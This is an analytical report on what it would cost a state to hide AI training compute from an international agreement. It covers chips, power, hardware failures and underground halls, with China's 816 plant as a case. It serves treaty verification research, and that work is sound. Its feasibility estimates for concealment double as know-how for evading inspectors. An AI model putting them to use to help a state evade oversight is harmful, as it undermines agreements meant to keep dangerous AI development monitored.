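# What It Costs a State to Hide AI Compute from an International Agreement

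## What a hidden AI cluster would consist of

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit it, because they believe that models trained with far more compute than today's could cause a catastrophe. A state that joined such an agreement and secretly broke it would need a large number of specialized chips, a building to hold them, electricity and cooling, and it would have to hide all of this from the other parties. Hiding makes each of these things more expensive, slower to build or less productive. How much it does so affects whether the state could train models at the frontier, meaning the scale of the largest training runs of its day, or only much smaller ones.

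### Chips, power and training runs

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the computation in a modern AI system. A cluster is a group of these chips wired together to share one task. In a training run, a cluster repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large body of data until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, usually written as FLOP (floating-point operations).

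AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, which means that each number takes up 16 binary digits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the unit at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, instead uses the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The two methods give the same count for any chip that is also twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

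Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard Nvidia cabinet, or rack, which holds 72 chips, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large cooling units outdoors. Most sites also have a row of backup generators and a substation.

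Analysts usually describe data centers in megawatts (MW), because electricity limits a site's size more than floor space does. IT power is what the computers draw, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). The PUE at full load matters most for planning, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes it is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. For a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, that switches and other shared machines add 14% to that, and that the rest of the site adds another 40% to the total. On those figures, about 41 MW of every 100 MW of facility power reaches the AI chips.

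The chips run below their rated speed because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another, and because a fault in one machine can stall many others. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a training run achieves.

### What the agreements would limit

The MIRI draft has the lowest limits of the detailed proposals. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and further training of a model that predates the agreement could use no more than 10^23. These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 x 10^24 operations.

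The draft also requires any networked group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. This limit is meant to make an illegal training run on unmonitored chips too slow to be practical. It does so at the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations, which sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to reach. But the same chips would pass the lower thresholds of 10^22 in 18 days and 10^23 in six months.

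Other proposals set the ban up to a thousand times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that name a threshold, including the MIRI draft. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the ban at 10^25 operations. *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre set it at 10^27 and require licensing from 10^25. Both also cap a cluster's speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. In *A Narrow Path* the speed cap is by far the tighter limit, since a cluster right at the cap would take about eight years to reach 10^27 operations at 40% utilization. A hidden site somewhat above 10,000 H100s would therefore breach that cap from the day it started up, whatever it trained.

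All these rules depend on the parties knowing where the chips are. On joining, each state would report its data centers to the others. A declared site is one that a state has reported and opened to whatever checks the agreement provides, such as inspectors, cameras or instruments on the power lines. A hidden site is one whose existence or real purpose the state keeps from the other parties, such as an unreported building or a known building that passes for something else. Koopmanschap and Barten also separate declared from undeclared chips when they divide the work of enforcement. In their account, inspectors must stop declared chips from doing forbidden work, track newly made chips into declared sites, and find undeclared chips. A state can also cheat with chips that are, or should have been, on the declared list, which is called diversion.

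### The frontier in late 2026

In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was second with about 946 MW. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With cooling and losses, its facility power would be about 1,500 to 1,700 MW. Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the leading sites draw about a gigawatt (1,000 MW).

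The size of the largest training runs is harder to establish because developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 x 10^26 operations. Newer models have very probably used more. If runs have kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest run of late 2026 would use 4 to 5 x 10^27 operations. The hardware for a run of that size exists, since Colossus 2 could perform about 5 x 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40% utilization.

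### From megawatts to operations

A hidden site's power can be used to calculate the size of the training run it could support. Dividing the site's power by the power per chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by each chip's speed in operations per second, the utilization and the length of the run in seconds gives the total number of operations in the run.

This report assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kW. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, the network and storage, and then by a PUE of 1.14, the 2023 average for specialized AI data centers, which gives 1.45 kW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) gives a similar figure for the first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW in March 2025, or about 1.5 kW per chip.

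At 1.4 kW each, a site with 100 MW of facility power runs about 70,000 H100s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilization, the calculation is:

70,000 x (0.99 x 10^15) x 0.4 x (8.64 x 10^6) ≈ 2.4 x 10^26 operations

This 100 MW site is the reference case below. Built openly, it would cost about $3 billion at Epoch's rate of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, with roughly two thirds spent on computer hardware. Output is proportional to power, so a 10 MW site would produce a tenth as much and a 1 GW site ten times as much.

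| Facility power | H100s | Operations in 100 days | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,000 | 2.4 x 10^25 | 4 days | 6 weeks | 14 months | 11 years |
| 100 MW | 70,000 | 2.4 x 10^26 | 10 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1,000 MW | 700,000 | 2.4 x 10^27 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |

Several inputs are debatable. Epoch AI's more recent method counts shared network equipment separately and uses the higher PUE of a site at full load, which puts an H100 at 1.7 to 2.0 kW. At 2.0 kW, the reference site would hold only 50,000 chips and perform 1.7 x 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten err low, using a round 1 kW per chip. Utilization of 30% would change the result to 1.8 x 10^26, and 50% would change it to 3.0 x 10^26. The run could also last longer than 100 days. Epoch sees economic reasons for commercial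 developers to stop at about nine months, and a run of that length at the reference site would reach 6.5 x 10^26.

Arithmetic at 8-bit precision matters more than any of these. Epoch believes that most frontier runs now use it. At the same utilization, it doubles the number of operations compared with 16-bit. The MIRI draft would count all of these operations because it uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. The table's figures are therefore conservative for a program that trains in 8-bit.

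The newer chips that companies are installing now also provide more computing power per megawatt. By Epoch AI's recent method, a megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s. Based on the site-by-site figures in its *AI data centers updates*, Meta's site in Aiken, filled with Nvidia's B300 chips, provides about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, with Google's TPU v7, provides about 1,400. The reference site would perform about 4 x 10^26 operations in 100 days with the B300 and nearly 5 x 10^26 with the TPU.

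A state without access to these chips gets less computing power per megawatt. The Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs mostly on Huawei's Ascend 910C, gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. With that hardware, the reference site would reach 1.7 x 10^26. A covert program that depended on Ascend chips would need almost three times as much electricity as one with TPUs for the same training run, and would have to remove almost three times as much heat.

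### Breaking the rule and matching the frontier

A small site can break the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations long before it can match the frontier. A 10 MW site would pass the limit in about four days, but it would need nearly six years to repeat the Grok 4 run and more than half a century to perform the operations that Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days. Even the 100 MW reference site, which would pass the limit in less than a day, would need seven months to repeat the Grok 4 run and almost six years to match those 100 days at Colossus 2.

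A higher training threshold is easier to police because only a very large hidden site can breach it quickly. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a 10 MW site would have to run for more than a decade to breach it, and the reference site for over a year. But a higher threshold also permits much more powerful models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, but a state can breach a low threshold with a fairly small site.

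How much a small breach matters depends partly on what everyone else is doing. If the other parties keep to the training limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden 10 MW site could in 100 days complete a run 24 times the size of the largest lawful one. That run would still be only about 1/200 the size of what Colossus 2 could train in the same time. The first comparison would matter more to a government that fears dangerous models, and the second to one that fears falling behind an unrestrained rival.

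The gap also narrows with time if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falling threefold each year. If this continued for three years, a 100-day run at the 10 MW site would match about 6.5 x 10^26 operations at today's efficiency, slightly more than Grok 4 used. This is part of why the MIRI draft restricts research on AI methods in addition to compute.

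## What counts as a concealment penalty and how penalties add up

The concealment penalty is the computing power a state loses by hiding an AI program instead of spending the same money and time on an open one. It has five parts. The state may pay more for the same equipment. It may build a smaller site, because others would notice a large one. Cooling may use a larger share of the site's electricity. The chips may do less useful work, because technicians and spare parts cannot move in and out freely. The site may also open later.

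A concealment penalty is measured against the same state building openly, so handicaps the state would have anyway do not count. For example, a state that can only get Huawei's chips needs more electricity for a given training run. The extra electricity counts as a concealment penalty only if hiding cuts the state off from better chips.

The penalty is also separate from the probability of detection and from the sanctions or sabotage that might follow detection. A state incurs the penalty even if nobody ever finds the site. But a state can often lower its chance of being caught by accepting a larger penalty, for example by building a smaller site, so an estimate of the penalty means little without some idea of how well hidden the site is. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) treat these questions separately in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. They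 first ask whether a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and conclude that a rich one could if it accepted "large cost and schedule penalties". They then ask whether others would detect it.

### The accounting formula

The parts of the penalty combine in the formula behind the earlier estimates for the 100 MW reference site:

training compute = number of chips x speed per chip x utilization x operating time

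The number of chips is the number the state holds or the number its hidden power supply can run, whichever is smaller. A higher PUE means the same supply can run fewer chips. Operating time is the part of the period left once the site is ready.

Suppose an open program runs for three years with 1,000 MW of facility power, a PUE of 1.2 and 40% utilization. The covert version has a tenth of the power, a PUE of 1.4 and 30% utilization, and it loses one of the three years to slower construction. Both use H100s, which need about 1.27 kW each before cooling and electrical losses. The open program can run about 654,000 chips and the covert one about 56,000.

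| | Open program | Covert program | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 10% |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Utilization | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Operating time | 3 years | 2 years | 67% |
| Total operations | 2.5 x 10^28 | 1.1 x 10^27 | 4% |

The covert program keeps about 4% of the open program's compute. The shares of compute left after each loss multiply, so several moderate losses can combine into a large one. Here, the smaller power supply alone cuts compute by a factor of 10, while the other three losses together cut it by a factor of 2.3. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on how large a site the state can hide.

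The penalties multiply only while power is the tighter limit. If the same state held 20,000 chips, it would perform about 3.7 x 10^26 operations in the two years, or 1.5% of the open program's total. It would have electricity to spare, so more power or better cooling would not increase its compute.

### Is money the main penalty?

Secret construction is expensive, but computers make up most of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. The facility is about a third of the total, so tripling its price would raise the total by about two thirds. The 100 MW reference site would then cost about $5 billion instead of $3 billion.

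The share varies with the price of the chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports figures from the manufacturer Foxconn of up to 3,557 racks of Nvidia's newest systems at roughly $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares 400 MW sites in the United States and China, assuming construction costs of $10 million and $6 million per megawatt, respectively.

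| Site | Hardware | Facility | Facility share | Rise in total if the facility's price triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large site, 1 GW of IT power | $26B | $12B | 32% | 63% |
| 1 GW site, Nvidia Vera Rubin | $32B | $15B | 31% | 62% |
| 400 MW site in the US, Nvidia GB200 | $5.6B | $4.0B | 42% | 83% |
| 400 MW site in China, Huawei CloudMatrix384 | $4.2B | $2.4B | 37% | 73% |
| 400 MW site in China, Nvidia H200 | $13.8B | $2.4B | 15% | 30% |

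ChinaTalk leaves out the network between racks for the GB200 and Huawei sites, so the facility's true share is probably somewhat lower for both. The Vera Rubin row counts everything except the racks as part of the facility.

The individual systems that a covert builder would have to adapt make up even smaller shares of the cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives estimates from the research firm Bernstein that cooling accounts for about 4% of the total, and generators and turbines for about 6%. If both tripled in price, the whole site would cost about 20% more.

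Electricity is a minor cost too. In Epoch AI's model, a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, is about $590 million of that, or 7%, so tripling its price would add 14% to the total. The model assumes grid power, and a private power plant would add to the facility's cost.

The same model spreads the price of buildings over more years than the price of chips, so each year's cost includes 13% of the facility's price but 24% of the price of servers and network equipment. At these rates, tripling the price of a $12 billion facility would raise the annual cost by about 37%, much less than the rise in the upfront cost. But this lower figure assumes the building will be used for many years, which a state that expects discovery cannot count on.

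With a fixed budget, a rise of two thirds in the total cost leaves the state with 60% of the compute, while the smaller power supply in the example leaves it with only 10%. The facility would have to cost 28 times its normal price for added cost alone to cut compute to a tenth. A higher price for chips would matter more, since doubling it adds as much to the total as tripling the price of the facility. So for a state that can afford a large open program, added cost is unlikely to be the main penalty. The larger problem is that the state may not be able to spend its whole budget at a site small enough to hide.

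### Repairs and lost utilization

One fault can stall a whole training run, because the chips usually have to finish each step together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused about 78% of the interruptions. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

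Operators have since become better at this. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 chips had 95% to 97% useful time and 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 interruptions for Llama 3. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a similar result from the Chinese company ByteDance, which kept 9,600 chips at 97% useful time for three months despite about 44,000 detected failures.

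Larger clusters lose more training time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to training. They raise this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups that can keep training while one recovers. An open program faces these losses too, so they are not a concealment penalty. A small hidden site would lose less time, since at Meta's recent rate a 10 MW site with 7,000 H100s would have about two interruptions a day.

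Hiding a cluster also makes broken hardware harder to replace, which adds to the penalty. *AIReSim (2026)*, a simulator of cluster reliability, includes spare servers because a run can continue only if other servers replace those out for repair. *SIGMA (2025)* describes a cluster of new AI chips where repair times depended mainly on the schedules of outside service companies. A hidden site that could not admit such companies would need its own technicians and parts.

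The share of failures that need a repair is uncertain. According to *Leto (2026)*, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of a 256-chip cluster found that it resolved 73%. If failures came at Meta's recent rate, and every failure that a restart did not fix removed a server for good, a site with no repairs would lose between 36% and 73% of its servers in two years. Over those two years, it would have an average of 56% to 80% of its servers, equivalent to utilization falling from 40% to between 22% and 32%.

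That calculation is pessimistic. Operators can clear many of the remaining faults remotely by resetting a chip or rebooting a server, as the error types listed in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) show. A hidden building on land could also have a resident repair crew. The 30% utilization assumed in the worked example is therefore cautious for a staffed site and more realistic for one that nobody can enter.

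The closest real case of a sealed site is Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Teague and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But these servers had no AI chips, and a training cluster also depends on huge numbers of optical connections, which technicians often fix by unplugging, cleaning and reconnecting them. Teague and colleagues think a state could make up for the lack of hands-on repairs with spare links and machines, though with severe delays.

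A site can spend more on spare hardware to reduce the utilization it loses. Lablup, a South Korean company, describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that kept three of its 63 servers, or about 5%, in reserve. A hidden site that bought 20% more computer hardware than it planned to run would add about 13% to its total cost. A state that was short of chips would have to take the spares out of its working cluster.

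### Impossible, uncompetitive or merely expensive

The claim that a state cannot hide frontier training could mean three things. Hidden training of a given size is impossible if the state could not complete it in secret with any amount of money or time. It is possible but uncompetitive if the state could complete it, but so late or with so little compute that developers training openly would be far ahead. It is merely expensive if the state could get about the same compute at about the same time by paying more.

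How much a concealment penalty matters depends on what the state wants. The covert program in the worked example would be uncompetitive against an open one with 25 times the compute. But it would still exceed the MIRI draft's limit by a factor of a thousand, so it would be expensive but sufficient for a state that only wanted to break that limit.

### The argument that frontier training cannot be hidden

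Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes that frontier-scale data centers "cannot be hidden" because they are too large and use too much power. Epoch AI makes a weaker claim, that a project of this kind is substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Space: a frontier training site covers a large area. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometers.
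2. Heat: nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that releases it outdoors is visible to satellites.
3. Power: the site needs about a gigawatt, roughly the average consumption of Seattle, and a state cannot supply that much unnoticed.
4. Scale: the chips must work together at one large site, so the state cannot avoid the first three problems by building small ones.
5. Time: construction takes years and thousands of workers, which gives the secret time to leak and the frontier time to move on.
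6. Chips: the state needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips or more, and cannot obtain them without the other parties noticing.

If all six are true, no state can train a frontier model in secret.

The premise about space is weak by itself. A rack that draws 100 kW has a footprint of about half a square meter, so the racks for a gigawatt of IT power would cover about 5,000 square meters, less than a soccer field. The rest of the site is aisles, cooling, electrical equipment and open land. The site is therefore hard to hide mainly because of its heat and power. Even from these, other states could tell only that a large industrial site exists, and they would still have to work out what it is for.

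Without the premise about scale, the argument would rule out only large sites. Rahman agrees that a single frontier-scale site cannot stay hidden but disputes the premise about scale. In Rahman's model, spreading a run of 10^25 operations over many small sites with ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. Hidden training at that size would be expensive but possible, though the model's costs rise steeply for larger runs.

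Construction times are stronger evidence that a secret data center would be uncompetitive than that it would be impossible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, though some of the dates are projections. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. But xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so a smaller site can open much sooner, at least when the builder doesn't need to hide it.

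The premise about chips applies no matter how the state arranges its sites, because the formula allows no more chips than the state holds. It is strongest when the parties have a reliable count of existing chips and track new ones from the factory. A state could get around it by building up an uncounted stock before the agreement begins.

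## Digging: the cost and time of underground halls

Satellites can photograph an ordinary data center, so a state might hide one inside a mountain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as "costly to conceal" and lists underground construction among available but expensive protective measures. Tunnel builders publish enough data on volumes, prices and speeds to estimate how much of that expense would come from digging.

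### How much rock would have to come out

The best guide to the space a cluster needs is Lefdal Mine Datacenter, which occupies a former olivine mine in western Norway. According to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a standard hall there is 12 meters high, has up to 800 square meters of computer space per floor and supplies 10 to 15 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* gives a total floor space of 120,000 square meters in 75 halls, or 1,600 square meters per hall, which matches two floors of 800. With a footprint of 800 square meters and a height of 12 meters, one hall takes up about 9,600 cubic meters.

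Underground halls do not require unusually dense racks. Lefdal offers 10 MW halls with air-cooled racks of up to 50 kW, or about 200 racks at that maximum. With liquid-cooled racks of 300 kW each, 10 MW needs about 33 racks, which a presentation by Lefdal Mine Datacenter shows on a single floor of a two-floor building.

The 100 MW reference site would have about 88 MW for its computers at a PUE of 1.14, so it would need nine 10 MW halls. It would also need tunnels, shafts, and plant rooms for transformers, pumps and heat exchangers. The estimate below assumes that the plant rooms take up as much space as the halls, and that the site lies 700 meters inside the mountain, as Lefdal does.

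| Part | Assumption | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Computer halls | 9 halls of 9,600 m³ | 86,000 m³ |
| Plant rooms | Same volume as the halls | 86,000 m³ |
| Access tunnels | 2 tunnels, 700 m long, 70 m² in section | 98,000 m³ |
| Tunnel linking the halls | 300 m long, 70 m² in section | 21,000 m³ |
| Shafts | 3 shafts, 200 m deep, 20 m² in section | 12,000 m³ |
| Total | | about 300,000 m³ |

That volume would fill a cube about 67 meters on a side. A looser layout would need more space. If Lefdal filled all 75 halls and drew the 200 MW that Data Center Dynamics gives as its potential, it would use 3,600 cubic meters of hall per megawatt. At that density, the reference site would need nearly 500,000 cubic meters, including tunnels and shafts. An underground power plant would add to either volume.

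### What the digging would cost

Helsinki has about 10 million cubic meters of underground space, which it uses for parking, sports, oil and coal storage, and the metro. Vähäaho (2014), in *Urban Underground Space Sustainable Property Development in Helsinki*, gives the average price of tunnels and caverns in Finland as €100 per cubic meter. This covers excavation, drainage, rock reinforcement and grouting (injecting a sealant to keep water out). Finnish builders usually leave hard rock bare. A cast concrete lining, which Vähäaho considers wasteful on one Hong Kong metro line, can add up to 200% to the cost.

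If construction prices have risen by half since 2014, these figures come to roughly $200 per cubic meter without a lining and $600 with one. Digging out the reference site would then cost $60 million to $180 million, compared with about $3 billion to build the whole site openly.

| Facility power | Rock removed | Cost of digging | Share of the cost of an open site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 68,000 m³ | $14–41 million | 5–14% |
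| 100 MW | 300,000 m³ | $60–180 million | 2–6% |
| 1,000 MW | about 2 million m³ | $0.4–1.2 billion | 1–4% |

The 10 MW site has one hall, one plant room and one access tunnel. It costs more per megawatt than a nine-hall site because its access tunnel has to be just as long. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 H100s, with each cluster needing about 6 MW, but putting twenty of them underground at separate sites would take far more tunneling than building a single large site.

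The Finnish price is only a rough guide. The European Commission's study of railway tunnels, *Annex 13 Case Study Tunneling*, warns that every tunnel is unique and that a standard unit cost is hard to establish. Finland also has excellent rock and very experienced builders. But the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. At ten times the Finnish price, or $2,000 per cubic meter, digging out the reference site would cost $600 million, a fifth of the price of the open site. The digging would cost as much as everything else only at $10,000 per cubic meter.

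The choice of chips changes how much computing power a dollar buys by much more than the 2% to 6% for digging. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that a site with 92 MW of IT power will hold 265,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, at a capital cost of $3.5 billion. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) estimates 51,000 H100-equivalents for $1.6 billion at a site with older chips. The Narvik site therefore gets about 2.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

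The industry still regards underground building as expensive. In *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, Miller (2026) calls it "an expensive solution" that doesn't suit every customer or place. That may well be true for a company that rents out space for ordinary servers, because the building makes up a much larger share of its costs than it does for an AI site.

### How long it would take

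Tunnel crews in hard rock usually work in a cycle of drilling, blasting, clearing the rubble and reinforcing the new surface. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Publication 1* (2020) reports that a crew of three to six typically advances 40 to 70 meters in a week of ten shifts, in tunnels with cross-sections of up to 70 square meters. At 40 meters a week, a crew in the largest of these tunnels would remove 2,800 cubic meters of rock.

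At that rate, one crew would need about two years to dig out the reference site. Several crews could work at once, but only after the access tunnels had reached the site. Two crews could drive those tunnels in about four months, and four crews could then dig the rest in another four months. A gigawatt site would take ten crews nearly a year and a half. More shifts would speed up the digging, while fractured or wet rock would slow it down. Surveys and design would take additional time.

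The site would then need its equipment. Lefdal, whose caverns already exist, says customers typically wait about 12 months from contract to deployment. A new underground site in good rock could therefore open 20 months to three years after the first blast. A surface site needs equipment too, so digging adds eight months to two years. That delay is two to six times as long as xAI reportedly took to build its first Colossus cluster.

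The state also has to dispose of the excavated rock. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter, the reference site would produce about 800,000 tonnes, or 27,000 loads for a 30-tonne truck. Over eight months, that is about 150 loads every working day. Broken rock takes up at least 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap ten meters high would cover about six soccer fields.

Such a heap would be easy to see from above, but it would only show that somebody was digging. Countries dig on this scale for many ordinary reasons. Norway excavated 4 to 5 million cubic meters of rock a year for tunnels and caverns when it had only 4 million people, so the reference site would have equaled three or four weeks of the country's digging. Singapore's oil storage caverns under Jurong Island, which opened in 2014, hold 1.47 million cubic meters.

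### China's 816 plant

China's 816 plant shows how badly a secret underground project can go. China's first plutonium complex was at Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert. In 1966, the country's leaders decided to build a copy of it in caverns under a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. The new plant was part of the Third Line, a program that put defense industries deep inland to protect them from attack. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, construction began in February 1967, but extremely hard rock made the digging very slow.

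The threat that had prompted the project grew after border clashes with the Soviet Union and the Soviet occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and China's leaders decided they could not wait for the caverns. They ordered a replacement, Plant 821, in a river valley near Guangyuan in Sichuan. Work began in October 1969, and the reactor started up in December 1973, just over four years later.

More than 20,000 soldiers dug around the clock for eight years at China's underground nuclear facility in Fuling, Chongqing, and over 60,000 people took part in the construction, according to Chinese television reports translated for the US government in the Open Source Center's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010). They removed 1.51 million cubic meters of rock, leaving 21 kilometers of tunnels and passages and a nine-level cavern almost 80 meters high.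 The rock above the plant was up to 200 meters thick. At least 70 people died, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The plant never operated. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (Swegle and Yeaw, 2021) reports that China suspended the project in June 1982 and ended it two years later. By then it had cost 740 million yuan, and workers had completed 85% of the construction and installed 60% of the equipment. China declassified the site in 2002 or 2003 and opened it to tourists in 2010.

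Swegle and Yeaw blame the cancellation on delays from building underground, while Smithsonian Magazine describes a shift in priorities from defense to economic growth. Both explanations can be true, because a plant that opened as fast as Plant 821 would have been running long before priorities changed. But digging accounts for only about half of the 17 years. The comparison with Plant 821 also exaggerates the effect of building underground, because China rushed that plant and gave it the largest share of the experienced staff from Jiuquan.

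The 816 plant is an outdated guide to digging speed. The soldiers who built it removed an average of 3,600 cubic meters a week, which is within the range for a single Norwegian crew of three to six people. The soldiers did more than dig, and their rock was unusually hard, but much of the difference in productivity must come from machinery. Even at the soldiers' pace, excavating the reference site's 300,000 cubic meters would take only about 19 months. The whole 816 plant had enough volume for about 500 MW of computing at the reference site's ratio of space to power.

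The plant's history is more informative about the risk of long projects. That risk would be greater for a covert AI program than it was for a plutonium program, because AI chips lose value every year the cavern isn't ready.

### Reusing mines and bunkers

Miller writes that underground data centers mainly occupy existing caves, mines and military shelters, so most avoid the digging. The Pionen data center, about 30 meters below Stockholm, occupies a civil defense bunker from 1943. Iron Mountain's data center in Boyers, Pennsylvania, shares a former limestone mine with a huge store of documents and media.

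Lefdal is a data centre in a reused mine. Its owners announced it in 2015 and opened it in 2017. A new grid connection in 2023 raised its power supply from 20 MW to 80 MW, all of which it was using by late 2025. A second phase would add 120 MW, for a total of 200 MW, and the company hopes to add another 200 MW on a deeper level. The mine could therefore hold the reference site, although the AI systems described there so far are small. Olivia, a Norwegian national supercomputer installed there in 2025, has 304 Nvidia AI chips and draws 219 kW.

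Reuse can save money as well as time. A Lefdal executive told Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* that building in the mine costs only 40% to 50% as much as building an above-ground data center. This is a sales claim, and the saving probably doesn't carry over to an AI site, where much of the cost is electrical and cooling equipment that a mine does not make cheaper. But it suggests that building in a suitable mine need not cost more than building on the surface.

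But suitable mines are rare. The Lefdal mine has large dry halls, up to 1 GW of hydro and wind power in the region, and a fjord 500 meters deep that supplies cold water. A state that reuses a mine or bunker has to accept its size and shape and whatever power and cooling are nearby. Other governments may already know about the site from maps, mining records or old intelligence files, and could watch the few places that are large enough.

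The main example of a data center in newly dug tunnels is Tencent's site in Guizhou, China. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels, which the internet company made in a hill by combining new excavation with natural caves. The site has five entrances, each about 15 meters high and divided into two floors. If the whole area is that high, the volume is about 450,000 cubic meters, or half that if the area counts both floors. Either way, a private company openly created roughly as much underground space as the reference site would need, though natural caves provided some of it.

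China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that Tencent's site has room for 300,000 servers, one sixth of them in tunnels inside the hill. A company that wants to protect only its most important data can leave the rest on the surface, but a covert program would have to put all its servers underground.

### Hardened data centers after the Gulf strikes

Interest in protected data centers grew after March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and water from fire suppression systems did further harm. In October, ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reported that two American companies, Traysar and Armada, planned to bury modular AI data centers for the US military. Traysar has a truck-mounted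 drilling rig, and Armada's largest module supplies 10 MW. Microsoft hinted in April at building protected data centers, according to the same report.

Some operators worried about drones before the strikes. When Lefdal expanded its power supply in 2023, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* quotes the company as saying it wanted to keep out people, drones and "other unfriendly activity".

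If many countries openly bury data centers, they will train more crews and develop standard designs. This would lower the cost of a hidden site only slightly, because digging is a small part of the total. It could do more to shorten the delay, since experienced contractors work faster and make fewer mistakes.

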